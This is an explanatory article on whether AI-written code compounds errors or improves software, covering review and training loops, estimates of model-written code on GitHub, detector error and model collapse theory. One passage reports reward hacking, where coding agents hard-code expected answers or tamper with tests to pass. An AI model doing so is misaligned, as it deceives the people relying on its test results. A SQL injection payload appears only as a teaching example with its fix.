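# Whether AI-written code improves software over time or compounds its own errors

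## The two feedback loops and the two arguments

A large language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, and a code model is one trained to write and edit source code. Programmers first used code models to finish the line they were typing. They now hand whole tasks to coding agents, which are models that read a repository (a software project's files and their history), edit it, run commands and tests, and submit the result. Models write a large share of new code (Kadam 2026, *Beyond Passing Tests*), and they increasingly review it too. Models therefore check, extend and learn from code that other models wrote.

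Engineers and researchers disagree about how AI-written code affects software over time. Some argue that errors build up from round to round, while others argue that tests, compilers and better models remove errors faster than models introduce them. The disagreement involves two feedback loops that are easy to confuse, one that changes codebases and one that changes the models themselves. Evidence about one loop often does little to settle questions about the other.

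### How developers train a code model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and code from all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss doesn't measure whether a program works, so the model also learns to reproduce bugs that occur often in the data.

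Much of the data comes from public repositories. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes The Stack, the most influential open collection. Its first version held 3.1 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The second version drew mainly on the Software Heritage archive and added GitHub discussions and proposed changes. The curators removed duplicates and selected code by licence, but neither step tests whether a program does what its author wanted.

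The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a smaller set of requests paired with good answers. People wrote many of the early sets by hand, but developers also use answers from models. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes one way to produce such answers. When the model nearly solves a task, the team gives it hints about what to inspect. If the resulting code passes the tests, the team keeps it and has the model regenerate the steps towards it as though there had been no hints. The team then adds the finished record to the training data.

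In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes the full training sequence for a current coding model. The team took an existing model, Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. They then ran reinforcement learning, in which the agent produces a group of different solutions to a sampled problem and the training procedure updates the parameters according to the quality of each.

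The reward often comes from tests. The KwaiKAT Team build their tasks mainly from changes that real projects have already accepted. The project's code change is the reference solution, and the tests that came with it are the verifier. Some of those tests fail before the change and must pass after it. Others already pass and must keep passing, so that a repair in one place does not break something elsewhere.

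### How a change reaches a codebase

Most projects keep a main branch, the version everyone builds on, and accept changes through pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into that branch. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages. A developer or an agent creates a separate branch, commits changes to it and opens the request. Automated checks then run. A compiler translates the source into a form the machine can execute and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Static analysis inspects the source for known faulty patterns without running it. A reviewer reads the changed lines, comments, and either approves the request or asks for changes. Once the reviewer approves it, someone merges it.

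How much of this happens depends on the repository's settings. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a certain number of approving reviews and a set of passing checks before a merge, but both are optional, a skipped check satisfies the requirement, and administrators can bypass the rules by default. Code that went through a pull request may therefore have been checked by a full test suite and two careful readers, or hardly checked at all.

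The reviewer can be a model. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended the full version of its automatic reviewer, Copilot code review, to pull requests that its own coding agent opens. Five days later, it let administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. If it is on and the project requires only one approval, Copilot's approval alone can meet the requirement.

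### The review loop and the training loop

Suppose that the order page of a web shop keeps crashing, and an agent with the task of stopping the crashes writes this Python function:

```python
def save_order(db, order):
    try:
        db.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "saved"
```

The `except` line catches any error the database raises, and `pass` discards it, which programmers call swallowing an exception. The page no longer crashes, but when the database is down, the shop reports the order as saved and loses it. Tests will still pass if the database always works in them.

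A second model now reviews the pull request. If it objects, the first model can revise the function so that a failed insert produces an error message. In this review loop, a model checks and revises code that it or another model wrote, without changing any model's parameters. If the reviewer approves, the function is merged and the fault enters one codebase. It can spread there, since the next agent to open the file may assume the pattern is the local convention and repeat it.

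Some months later, a developer gathers public repositories for a new training corpus, including the one that contains the function. Pretraining on it and many functions like it makes the new model somewhat more likely to swallow exceptions in unrelated projects. This is the training loop, in which model-written code enters the data that a later model learns from. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes this loop at the scale of GitHub, where models write code that enters repositories, and those repositories enter the next corpus.

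The two loops also need different fixes. One commit fixes the shop's code, but it doesn't change a model that has already learned from the old version. A better model doesn't change the shop's code until someone uses it to review the code. Code in a private repository may never reach a training corpus, in which case only the review loop affects it. Reinforcement learning is a more direct training loop, because the model trains on its own attempts, which don't have to pass through a repository first.

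Both loops contain gates, rules that decide which code a codebase or a training set accepts. Song and colleagues write the effect of a gate as a reweighting. For a task *x*, let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and let *r*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

*q*(*c* | *x*) = *p*(*c* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *c*) / *Z*(*x*),

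where *Z*(*x*) is the share of all the model's programs for that task that the gate accepts. A simple case brings out what matters. Let a share *e* of the programs be faulty, and let the gate accept sound programs at rate *a* and faulty ones at rate *b*. The faulty share among accepted programs is

*e*′ = *eb* / (*eb* + (1 − *e*)*a*).

A gate lowers the share of faulty programs only if it rejects faulty programs at a higher rate than sound ones. If 20% of programs are faulty and the gate accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones, about 8% of the accepted programs are faulty. If it accepts both kinds at the same rate, the share stays at 20%, however many programs it rejects.

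Much then depends on where the verdict comes from. An outside gate, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker, applies the same rule whichever model wrote the code. With a self-gate, the model that wrote the code also scores it, so *a* and *b* can drift as the model changes. For example, a model that starts to write more swallowed exceptions may also start to rate them more highly. A reviewer model from another developer is not a self-gate, but it may have been trained on much the same data, so the two models may have a shared blind spot, a kind of error that both miss.

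### Four measures of quality

Whether software improves depends on what one measures. The usual reference is ISO/IEC 25010, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission that divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Kadam applies four of them to source code, and these matter most here: correctness, efficiency, maintainability and security. The definitions below follow ISO/IEC (2023), the current edition, for the first two and ISO/IEC (2026), the draft of a companion standard on measurement, for the last two.

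| Measure | Meaning | Usual evidence in source code |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The product gives accurate results to its intended users | Tests |
| Maintainability | The intended maintainers can modify the product effectively and efficiently | Complexity, naming, structure, and code smells (patterns that make code harder to understand or change without necessarily making it fail) |
| Efficiency | The product works within set limits of time and throughput and is economical with resources | Running time and memory, against a reference solution |
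| Security | The product gives people only the access to data that their authorization allows, and defends against attack | Known types of vulnerability |

These can move apart. The following program looks up a user by name in a small database, and two tests accompany it:

```python
import sqlite3

def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

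def test_find_user():
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    db.execute("CREATE TABLE users (id, name, email)")
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES (1, 'Ada', 'ada@example.org')")
    assert find_user(db, "Ada") == [(1, "ada@example.org")]
    assert find_user(db, "Bob") == []
```

Both tests pass, but the function inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into the database command. A visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the condition true for every row and receives every user's address. This attack, called SQL injection, has been known for decades. *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, a change to Python's documentation, includes a query of the same form under the comment "Never do this -- insecure!" A placeholder prevents the attack by passing the name to the database separately, so the database never runs it as part of the command.

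The tests don't measure ease of maintenance either. If an agent copies the query into thirty functions, every test still passes, but renaming the `email` column then takes thirty edits. The tests also show little about speed, because the table has only one row. They check correctness only for the cases they cover. For example, they miss that a customer called O'Brien breaks the query, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name too early.

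Kadam does not merge the four measures into a single score. That is the right choice for this question, because an average could rise while the code became easier to attack.

### The compounding argument

Song and colleagues give the case for accumulation in some detail. Generated code often has bugs, incomplete logic and missing edge cases; agents can open pull requests faster than people can read them; and a biased model reviewer may come to treat the writer's degraded output as normal. In numbered form, with the evidence that would test each step:

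1. **Model-written code contains errors.** The test is a count of faults in code from current models, on all four measures, ideally beside human code for the same tasks.
2. **That code enters training data or codebases.** Here one needs estimates of how much model-written code repositories and corpora contain after filtering, and of how long its faults survive there.
3. **Filters and reviewers miss the same errors that the writing models make.** Researchers can plant known faults, or collect bugs that came to light later, and see whether writer and reviewer fail on the same ones more often than chance would produce.
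4. **So errors grow from round to round.** This calls for experiments that repeat the training or the review many times, and for studies that follow real projects over years.

The last step does not follow from the other three, which show at most that errors persist. A model that exactly copied a corpus with 20% faulty programs would write 20% faulty programs, and so would its successor. For the share to grow, each round must add new faults to those it inherits. In the training loop, theories of model collapse offer a mechanism for this. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained, generation after generation, on earlier models' output. In a codebase the mechanism would have to be different, such as new code that relies on faulty old code or repairs that break something else, so each loop needs separate evidence.

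### The improvement argument

Defenders of the opposite conclusion can point to how developers already train code models. The KwaiKAT Team, for instance, put a great deal of effort into building environments in which tests can tell a working solution from a broken one, and use the verdicts to select what the model learns from. The argument runs:

1. **Something outside the model can check correctness.** To test this, one would look at how many wrong programs get past real test suites, and at how much ordinary software work comes with a specification exact enough to check.
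2. **Code that passes the check is better than the model's average output.** The evidence would be a comparison of accepted and unfiltered code, above all on measures that the check does not score.
3. **Models and reviewers improve.** Successive models should do better on tasks that appeared after their training, and reviewers should catch a larger share of the faults that newer writers still make.
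4. **So errors shrink.** The same long-running experiments and field studies bear on this as on the compounding argument, together with trials in which newer models repair older code and researchers count the faults removed and introduced.

The checks are the weak point. The database lookup passed its tests but was insecure, so an argument that starts from correctness extends to security or maintainability only if those are checked too. Selecting code by tests can also encourage reward hacking, in which an attempt scores well without doing the task. The KwaiKAT Team call passing tests "necessary but not sufficient" because some attempts pass by hard-coding the expected answer or tampering with the tests. The team therefore also grade how the agent reached its solution, partly with heuristic scores, which are harder to defend as objective than test results.

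Models could improve even if the training loop is harmful. A new model may be better than the last because its developers used more computing power or better human data, even though the model-written code in its corpus reduced the improvement. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the model-written code.

Both arguments depend on whether each round adds more faults to a codebase than it removes. The answer can differ by type of fault. A project with thorough tests but no security checks could produce fewer wrong results for years while its injection flaws increased.

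## How much model-written code reaches training data

The compounding argument holds only if later models are trained on code that earlier models wrote. The amount of such code in their training data depends on its share of the sources that model developers collect and on how much of it passes their filters. Researchers have estimated that share repeatedly since 2025. How much passes the filters is harder to establish because the developers of the leading models publish little about their data.

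### Estimates for public code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a neural network to tell machine-written Python functions from human-written ones. They started with 4,000 human-written functions, many of them from 2018, before capable code models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description alone, so the two sets of functions did similar jobs. On functions held back from training, the network reached an AUC of 0.964, which means that a randomly chosen machine-written function scored higher than a randomly chosen human-written one about 96% of the time.

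Daniotti and colleagues applied the classifier to 31 million functions from public commits between 2019 and 2024, keeping only functions in which a commit had changed over 80% of the lines. They estimate that by December 2024, AI wrote 30.1% of such functions from contributors in the United States, 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. American newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, while the most experienced users used it for 28%. The data cover a single programming language and end before coding agents were common.

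The other approach is to search for the traces that agents leave. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: a commit from the agent's own account, a signature in the commit message, a tag on the developer's name, and a configuration file addressed to the agent. Searching for any one kind alone misses many commits. By October 2025 they could attribute 850,157 commits to Anthropic's Claude Code, but a search for its account found only 28,154 of them. A separate dataset contained 814,522 pull requests opened by OpenAI's Codex, but they found recognisable traces of Codex in only 843 commits. Projects often squash a pull request into one new commit when they merge it, which erases the attribution.

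In the same census, commits with an AI attribution rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These figures cover only the 315,426 projects with at least one such commit, so the attributed share of all public commits was lower.

Later counts differ widely. For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected commits from 1,226 established repositories and identified five agents by their signatures. AI World (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% to 10% in seven months across a million critical open-source repositories. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) samples pull requests across public GitHub. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), gives the highest figure. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of pull requests that began with an agent's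 draft was still 17% in March.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | New or heavily changed Python functions, US contributors | December 2024 | 30.1% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits, in projects with at least one attributed to AI | March 2026 | 6.7% |
| AI World | Pull requests to critical open-source repositories | May 2026 | 10% |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Commits in established repositories | June 2025 to August 2026 | 5.9% |
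| Amplifying | Sampled pull requests on public GitHub | To 27 September 2026 | 32.5% |
| GitHub | Pull requests on GitHub; its totals generally include private repositories | September 2026 | Over 40% |

These figures are compatible. Established projects seem to take in less agent code than GitHub as a whole, and projects reject some of the pull requests that these sources count. Companies report still higher shares for their own code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), for example, cites a report that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, but that code is mostly private.

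Crawlers collect code that has built up over decades, so models' share of all code is smaller than their share of new code. If a year's work adds a fifth to the existing code and models write 30% of the addition, their work that year makes up 5% of the new total. But the total is growing quickly. EconoTimes reports that GitHub logged 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the figure for the previous September. A corpus that favours recent code will therefore contain much more model-written code than one that samples all years evenly.

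### Missing traces and false alarms

Counts based on traces are lower bounds on AI use, because Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text and Cursor lets them switch its signature off. Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify unsigned agent commits. They hid the signatures in their data, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. The best AUC was 0.859, but human commits outnumbered agent commits by about sixteen to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced more false alarms than correct detections. At best 33% of the flagged commits came from agents, so using such a detector to clean a corpus would remove at least two human commits for every agent commit.

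Most of the signal came from the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, against 10 for a human one. A corpus of source files doesn't contain those messages, and the AUC fell to 0.716 when detection used the code change alone. The detectors also performed poorly on agents that were absent from their training data. A detector that relied on word frequencies scored 0.524 on Claude Code, barely better than chance.

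Developers sometimes acknowledge a model's help in a comment. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) found 35,361 such comments in Python and JavaScript files. That is far below the commit counts, and the searches also produced false matches, including code by a human programmer named Claude.

Detectors that read code can also mistake human-written code for a model's. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called DetectCodeGPT on yearly snapshots of eight projects. It inserts spaces and line breaks into code and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to it, on the assumption that the drop is larger for machine-written code. In October 2021, less than four months after GitHub released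 the first preview of Copilot, it flagged 82% of the code in go-github, a Go library, and 57% in Guava, Google's Java library. By 2025 the figures had dropped to 70% and 38%. The flagged share fell clearly in four of the eight projects and rose clearly in one.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the early figures arise because the detector misclassifies repetitive human code, especially tests, as AI-written. They also suggest that newer models may write code that is harder to recognise. When they lowered the detection threshold by 20%, the detector flagged over 90% of the code in every project.

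The arithmetic shows how such errors distort an estimate. Let *y* be the true share of model-written code, *t* the rate at which the detector flags model-written code, and *f* the rate at which it wrongly flags human code. The flagged share is

*d* = *ty* + *f*(1 − *y*).

Suppose *t* is 90%, *f* is 10% and models wrote 5% of the code. The detector flags 14%, almost three times the true share, and about two thirds of what it flags is human. Daniotti and colleagues correct for this by solving the equation for *y*:

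*y* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Here the correction recovers the 5% if both rates hold for the code being tested. Researchers measure these rates on labelled samples, and real repositories may differ. If *f* is really 14%, a flagged share of 14% means there is no model-written code. At a flagged share of 34%, correcting the same mistake only lowers the estimate from 30% to 26%. Detectors therefore have the most trouble measuring small shares, which are what one needs to measure in older code.

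A change in *t* can produce a false trend. If models steadily write 30% of the code but newer models cut the detection rate from 90% to 60%, the flagged share falls from 34% to 25%, and a correction that still assumes 90% gives an estimate of 19%. A similar change could explain part of the decline that Ji and colleagues saw. It can't explain the go-github results, where the false-alarm rate *f* must have changed if models had written essentially none of the code in 2021, because an unchanged *f* of 82% would turn the 2025 flagged share of 70% into a negative estimate.

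The estimate by Daniotti and colleagues is more credible because their corrected series starts near zero in 2020, as it should. Its weak point is *t*, which they measured on unedited code from three OpenAI models. Developers edit such code before they commit it, and they also use other models.

### From a repository to a corpus

The usual filters were not designed to keep out model-written code. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), Lozhkov and colleagues describe how they built The Stack's second version, which many later projects reuse. They started with a September 2023 snapshot of the Software Heritage archive and kept only files with permissive licences or no licence. A licence sets out who may reuse a file but gives no information about whether a person or a model wrote it.

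They then removed near-duplicates. The procedure breaks each file into overlapping sequences of five words or symbols and compares the resulting sets *A* and *B* by their Jaccard similarity, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. If the similarity is about 0.7 or more, it removes one of the files. This stops a widely copied file from dominating the corpus, whether a person or a model wrote it. But if a thousand shops used the order function that swallowed its exceptions, every copy would remain as long as the files containing them differed enough.

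Another filter removes automatically generated files by searching their first few lines for phrases such as "auto-generated". Conventional code generators add such notices, but an agent editing a file in someone's project usually doesn't.

More recent pipelines add a quality classifier. Allal and colleagues (2025, *SmolLM2*) built Stack-Edu from The Stack v2 by having a Llama model grade code samples for educational value, training small classifiers to predict those grades, and keeping the files that scored at least 3 out of 5. ByteDance Seed (2025, *Seed-Coder*) used a similar method, with a DeepSeek model grading readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Models' grades therefore already affect which code enters training sets, and none of these criteria is correctness. Model-written code tends to be neatly formatted and amply commented, so such a classifier may accept it more readily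 than human code with the same faults.

A date cut-off is the only dependable way to exclude model-written code from training data. Code from before 2020 is almost entirely human-written, but it contains no examples of later libraries or language versions for a model to learn from. The 2023 snapshot behind The Stack v2 predates coding agents but not Copilot or ChatGPT. A developer who crawls GitHub today also collects code written by agents.

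Curators could instead drop projects that contain instruction files for agents. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted about 1.1 million files named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md on GitHub in October 2026. But this rule would discard code that people wrote before their project added such a file. Khosravani and Mockus mention the .NET runtime, which added a Copilot instruction file after some 24 years of development. The rule would also miss agent code in projects that have no instruction file.

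Model-written code can also reach training data through coding assistants, as well as through public repositories. A notice in GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* says that from 24 April the company uses the inputs, outputs and code snippets of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users for training unless they opt out. The outputs are model-written, but what users did with them may help a model developer judge their quality.

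The leading laboratories disclose much less about their training data than the makers of open corpora do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists public web data up to March 2025, data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and data generated inside the company. It mentions filtering by deduplication and classification. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives even less detail. Neither card states how much code the training data contains or how much of that code models wrote. Outsiders can estimate how much model-written code was available to crawl, but not how much of it these companies kept.

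### Accidental intake and deliberate rewriting

Some developers deliberately put model-written code into training data. The Qwen Team (2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite noisy data for its successor, Qwen3-Coder. The premise of the compounding argument, that later models train on earlier models' code, is therefore true of at least one major model family, regardless of how much code on GitHub is model-written.

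Model-written code in training data isn't necessarily harmful. A developer who collects it by accident doesn't know which files a model wrote, which model wrote them or what it was asked to do. A developer who deliberately uses synthetic data chooses the model and the prompt, can compare the output with the original and test it before training, and decides how much to include. The amount matters because the predictions of model collapse theory depend heavily on how real and synthetic data are mixed.

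Fujii and colleagues (2025) tested model-rewritten code as training data in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They took Python files from The Stack v2 and removed those that did not parse, then those that scored badly in a style checker. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote the remaining files in two passes. The first pass enforced a consistent style, with clear names and comments. The second made each program self-contained and replaced inefficient algorithms. The resulting dataset, SwallowCode, holds about 16 billion tokens.

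To measure the effect, they continued pretraining a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 50 billion tokens in each run, changing only the code portion of the data. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with tests, the model trained with SwallowCode had a first-attempt success rate 17.0 percentage points higher than the one trained with Stack-Edu. On a version with stricter tests, the gain was 17.7 points. They also trained models on the output of each stage and found that rewriting the code improved results more than filtering it did.

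In this comparison, model-written code was better training material than human code selected by a classifier. Part of the gain may be knowledge passed down from a stronger model, since the rewriter had almost nine times as many parameters as the model that learned from it. That advantage shrinks when a model rewrites data for a successor of similar strength. HumanEval also rewards short, self-contained functions like those the second pass produced, and its tests cover only correctness.

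## Model collapse and the assumptions it rests on

The SwallowCode experiment covered a single round of learning from model-written code, but the argument that errors compound concerns many rounds. Since 2023, theorists have studied chains in which each model learns from the previous model's output, mostly using models simple enough to solve exactly. Their results seem to contradict one another. In one theorem the error grows indefinitely, in another it stays within a small bound, and in a third a corpus with 1% synthetic data causes harm. The theorems use different definitions of collapse and different assumptions about which data the next model is trained on.

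### Four meanings of one term

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next with its output, so the next generation represents reality less accurately. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original and often varies much less.

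Other researchers use the term "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of it, some of them conflicting. For code, four meanings matter most.

| Meaning | What researchers measure | What it might look like in code |
|---|---|---|
| Rising error | Average loss on real data, round after round | Each model handles ordinary tasks less well than the last |
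| Shrinking variance | The spread of the model's output | Every request for a booking page yields much the same program |
| Lost rare cases | Loss on improbable data, or whether such data still appear | Calls to a little-used library disappear, as do checks for unusual input |
| Slower scaling | How fast the loss falls as the training data grow | Doubling the corpus brings a smaller gain than before |

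Researchers even define "rising error" differently, with some counting any increase and others only an increase without limit. In an image-generation example given by Schaeffer and colleagues, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but a second team cited the same plot as evidence that collapse had not happened, because the error had stopped rising.

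### Refitting a bell curve

The simplest case is a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Each round consists of drawing *n* samples from the current curve and fitting a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The next round starts from the new curve.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own average. This comes out slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. If *v*ₜ is the variance in generation *t*, then

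E[*v*ₜ₊₁ | *v*ₜ] = (1 − 1/*n*) *v*ₜ, and so E[*v*ₜ] = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ *v*₀.

With *n* = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%. The mean also moves, and by then its expected squared distance from its starting point is 63% of the original variance.

The expected variance is higher than what a typical run retains, because a few runs keep a wide curve and pull the average up. The median run retains only about 13% of the variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens with near certainty in a single sequence of models. Developers of large models train only one sequence, so they don't observe the average over many.

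With *n* samples per generation, the variance takes about *n* generations to fall to 37% of its original value, so a million samples would need a million generations. Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar pattern for a distribution over separate outcomes. The expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the distribution's entropy, a measure of its variety. They estimate that at the scale of web data, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

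Rare patterns disappear much sooner. If a pattern has probability *q* and each round draws *M* samples, the chance that a round contains no copy of it is (1 − *q*)ᴹ, or roughly e^(−*qM*). A pattern expected to appear five times in the first round has a 0.7% chance of vanishing in that round. But its count drifts up and down from round to round, so the chance that it has vanished by the tenth is about 42%. A pattern that vanishes cannot return in this model.

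In code, a rare pattern might be a call to a library for one make of laboratory instrument, or the branch of a date function that handles 29 February. Losing the pattern would barely change a model's average loss, and might not change its pass@1 score on common exercises at all. Unlike a model that only counts patterns, a neural network can infer a missing one from similar patterns or from documentation. This helps more with an edge case that follows from a general rule, such as the leap year, than with an interface whose argument order is arbitrary.

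### The original theorem and experiment

Shumailov and colleagues prove a related result for a Gaussian fitted with unbiased estimates, which divide by *n* − 1 and so remove the average shrinkage. The variance of the fitted Gaussian still goes to zero with probability one. Its average across runs stays constant only because increasingly rare runs have very large variances. The expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes entirely from drift in the estimated mean, although readers often connect it with the lost tails.

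The result assumes that each model learns only from the output of the model immediately before it. The original article misprinted the parameters for this assumption, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrects them.

They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They used the resulting synthetic dataset, which was the same size as the original, to fine-tune the next model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34.

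Perplexity rose again once the models were trained on generated text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an earlier version of the experiment in which perplexity eventually settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models produced more text that was probable under the first model, and also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original text.

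Much of the damage may have come from the method used to generate text from the models. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared beam search with other methods over nine generations of purely synthetic training. With SmolLM2, beam search raised perplexity from 13.4 to 88.9, while sampling each token in proportion to its probability raised it only to 14.8. The method mattered less with the older GPT-2, whose perplexity rose from 29 to 78 with beam search and to 59 with proportional sampling.

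Pretraining on code doesn't meet the main assumption, that generated data replaces human data, because human code from earlier years stays in the corpus. Fine-tuning can come closer, for example when a developer trains each model only on its predecessor's solutions. Drayson and colleagues note that beam search is rare in open-ended writing, but programmers may want less randomness than novelists do. Mild narrowing also did harm in their tests. When they made SmolLM2 slightly more likely to choose probable tokens, perplexity rose to 23.7 and a measure of the text's diversity fell by about 70%.

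### Replace and accumulate

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement, where the model's output from each round replaces all earlier training data, with accumulation, where that output is added to the earlier data, including the original human data.

They worked out the difference for linear regression. A true rule with *d* coefficients produces labels for *T* inputs, with random noise of variance *σ*² in each label. The first model estimates the coefficients by least squares. It then labels the same inputs afresh, again with random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. The test error, the expected squared gap between the *n*th model's predictions and the true rule's, is

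- under replacement: *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*
- under accumulation: *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × π²/6.

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10 times the first model's if each new batch of data replaces the old, but 1.55 times if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, it levels off at about 1.64 times the first model's, even though the human share of the data approaches zero. This is because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the coefficients 1/*i* as far as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/*i*² of the first model's squared error.

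Having more data explains only part of this. In a third arrangement, the synthetic dataset grows every round but the original data are discarded, and the error grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*, slowly but without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the data raised the loss in every configuration, while accumulating it kept the loss level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether a chain of models stays close to its starting data, regardless of whether people wrote that data. Accumulating data gave less protection to an image model that generated faces. The model's error rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

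Error can stay bounded and still be higher than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the last model in a chain trained on accumulating data can do worse than one trained only on the real data.

New code adds to existing corpora more than it replaces them, but model developers filter those corpora and train on a selection. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which data accumulate but each model trains on only a fixed-size sample. Test loss seemed to stabilise in experiments, though no theorem covered this case when they wrote.

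The bound also assumes that the noise is random, so errors from different rounds partly cancel. But models' coding errors are often biased in the same direction. One reason, described in *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), is that common methods of generating text favour probable sequences, so even a perfect model would produce the most common patterns too often.

The same regression shows what a systematic error does. Suppose that each generation's labels shift a coefficient by a constant *b* from the value the model had learned. After *n* rounds of accumulation, the total shift is

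*b* (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*),

which is 1.9*b* after 10 rounds and 4.2*b* after 100, and has no upper limit. Under replacement it would be 9*b* and 99*b*. If every model swallows exceptions slightly more often than its training data do, keeping the old code slows the drift without stopping it.

### Small shares and slower scaling

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier result, also for linear regression. They train one model on a mixture in which a share *p* of the examples is synthetic. The synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones, and *c*² measures the average squared gap between the two rules. When the number of examples *N* is much larger than *d*, the error on real data is approximately

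*σ*²*d*/*N* + *p*²*c*².

The first term shrinks as the corpus grows, but the second stays constant if *p* and *c* are fixed, so more data eventually stop helping. This is what "collapse" means in the warning about corpora with as little as 1% synthetic data. The remaining error can be very small. At 1% synthetic data, it is one ten-thousandth of *c*², which would matter only for a model that was already extremely accurate. At 30%, it is 9% of *c*².

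*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of floor when the model learns by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. The floor therefore isn't specific to solving the regression in a single step.

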